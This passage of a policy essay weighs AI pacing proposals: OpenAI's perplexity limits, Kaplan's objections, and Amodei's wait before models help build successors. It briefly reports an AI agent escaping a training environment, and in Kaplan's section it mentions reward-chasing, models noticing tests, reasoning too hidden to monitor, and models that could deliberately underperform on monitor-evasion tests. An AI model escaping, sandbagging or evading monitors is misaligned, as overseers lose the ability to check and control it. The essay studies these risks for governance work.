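Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed the second clause on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and that passing each one should require proof of adequate safeguards. OpenAI argues that cautious developers need shared rules so that they aren't left behind. Its pause in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, came "at a real competitive cost".

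For the yardstick, they suggest perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki had done a week earlier. A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of a text, called a *token*, which may be a word or part of one. For each token, the model gives a probability p to the one that actually comes next. The log-perplexity over n tokens is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its log-perplexity is 1.04. Its perplexity is e to that power, or about 2.8, which means its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Because better models have lower log-perplexity, a limit on ability has to be written as a minimum log-perplexity.

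According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which looks like a small change for such a large difference in what the models can do. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70.

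It's hard to predict how soon a developer would reach a given limit. Writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The models' log-perplexity on code from OpenAI's own codebase, which was kept out of their training, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's strongest unreleased model in November stood at 0.732. At the old rate, OpenAI would take about 17 months to reach 0.70. At the new rate it would take about two and a half months, so a body that reviewed the limit once a year could easily be too late.

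### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, considers log-perplexity (which he calls pretraining loss) an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives his figures. The ability scores here come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

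| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses aren't comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

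Kaplan's second objection is that developers can raise a model's perplexity without making it less capable. They could change how fast the model learns near the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler trick.

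Changing the tokens is one such trick. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that different ways of splitting text into tokens give different scores. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.68 on a passage of 100 tokens, for a total of 68. If its developer splits the same passage into 80 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the average rises to 0.85. The model predicts the passage as well as before, but its score is now above a minimum of 0.70. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this particular problem. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily prepare a shared set of test data, which every developer would need in any case.

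The third objection concerns safety. If a limit covered only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to realise it was being tested. He also concedes that a stronger pretrained model can do more without writing its reasoning down, which makes it harder to monitor.

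He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three measures: overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers would find it harder to game a score for overall ability, because they would have to make their product worse or lie about it.

This creates a trade-off for a purpose-limited device. Developers can fake a poor perplexity without losing much revenue, because customers don't pay for low perplexity. A limit on perplexity passes the second step easily for the same reason. Customers do pay for overall ability, so faking a low level of it is expensive, but a limit on it also directly limits the quality of what they can buy. I suspect most measures of general ability have one problem or the other. Tests of a model's ability to evade monitors may do better on both counts, since few customers want that ability, though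 a model could still deliberately do badly on them.

### Would a perplexity limit pass?

OpenAI's version fails the first step because, as Constantin notes, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. A complete clause could qualify as a limit on ability if an outside body set the figure and supplied the test data.

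It would then pass the second step. A price cut doesn't change how well a model predicts held-out code, and an auditor could send the device either "within the limit" or "past the limit". The exact figures should stay with the auditor, because colluding firms could use them to check each other's quality. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

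The third step depends on how evenly the limit affects the two firms. In the earlier example, the leader's model is worth 100 to buyers and the follower's is worth 80. The price would fall to 10 if the follower caught up, while a monopolist could charge 100. If the limit holds both models to the same quality, the price is still 10 and the score is zero. But two firms can have the same perplexity and very different products, as GPT-4o and o3 did. If the limit stops the follower from catching up, the leader can keep charging 30, and the score is 20/90, or 22 per cent.

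The firm with the better reinforcement learning may gain most. Developers outside the pact gain too, and everyone inside it saves money on pretraining. OpenAI and Anthropic may each prefer the metric that favors their own models, and outsiders can't easily check this while the two companies measure loss on different data.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that developers would keep finding better training methods and saving them up, so ability could jump if the limit loosened or one developer broke it. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, and would like it more if it also restricted research on those methods. A jump in ability would make the forecast in the fourth step difficult, because prices and quality could look poor for a year and then suddenly improve.

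Kaplan's reply also affects the earlier template for capping training compute. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The template's lowest cap, 3 × 10²⁶, wouldn't have restricted any of those models, so a clause like this could pass every test for market effects and still do nothing for safety.

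### Waiting before a model builds its successor

The third clause comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei opposes a general pause but wants legal speed limits on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

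Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, and a rough calculation supports him. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose research goes at double speed with the newest model and, at a guess, one and a half times normal speed with the previous one, which remains available during the wait. A new generation then takes 120 days without a wait.

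| Wait | Time to the next generation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 123.5 days | 3.5 days |
| 60 days | 135 days | 15 days |
| 90 days | 142.5 days | 22.5 days |

Even the longest wait, 90 days, delays the next generation by only about three weeks. The wait may be more useful than that short delay suggests if evaluators use it to find out whether the new model is safe to employ. The delay would be longer if each model were a much better researcher than the last.

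To enforce the wait, someone has to determine when training ended and what the developer then used the model for. Anthropic's promise covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", which depends on the purpose of the work, and purpose is hard to check. An engineer who asks the new model to repair a slow data system may be helping customers, the next training run or both. A rule about access would be easier to check. For example, it could require the developer to keep the new model away from its research code and training clusters until the wait was over. This would also slow some safety research, unless the safety staff had a separate cluster.

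Developers could also avoid the wait by moving in small steps. Anthropic's three unreleased models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November on its ability index. If the wait applied only to a model at least 7 points better than the one before, neither step would have triggered it, although the score rose by 10.5 points in three months. Each new model should therefore be compared with the last one that completed a full wait. Unfinished versions have to count too, or a developer could use a model for research and say that it was still in training.

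The wait sets back the leading developer most, because it has the best model for its researchers to use, and followers may gain a few weeks. Developers can sell the new model during the wait, and might even use idle research chips to serve customers, which would lower prices. The attacking team could still look for a way to profit from the delay. If a follower would have caught up after six months, cutting the price from 30 to 10, and the wait postpones this by a month, the average price over the year rises from 20 to about 21.7. A monopolist would charge 100, so the score is about 2 per cent.

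A device could enforce the clause without market data, but the evaluators would see a good deal of that data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate their computing power. Tracking computing power would help to catch a hidden research project, but it would also reveal how much goes to customers. The evaluators should keep the allocation data to themselves and send the device only "waiting", "finished" or "used too early".

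They would need the developers' trust to see all this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that a developer may grant access but restrict what the evaluators publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from rivals. A one-word reading would avoid that problem, but the public would have to trust the evaluators that it was correct.

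Amodei wants the wait to be law, which would avoid the dispute over antitrust waivers. If firms adopted it by contract instead, there would be another way around it. Suppose firm A puts a new model on sale but keeps it from its own researchers. Firm B could buy access on the first day and use A's model to build its own. A might ask for a clause that lets it refuse to sell to B, but that would be a market term, and a court could call it a boycott. It would be better for each firm's wait to cover every new frontier model, whoever built it. B could still buy A's model on the first day for customer service, but couldn't use it for AI research until the wait was over.
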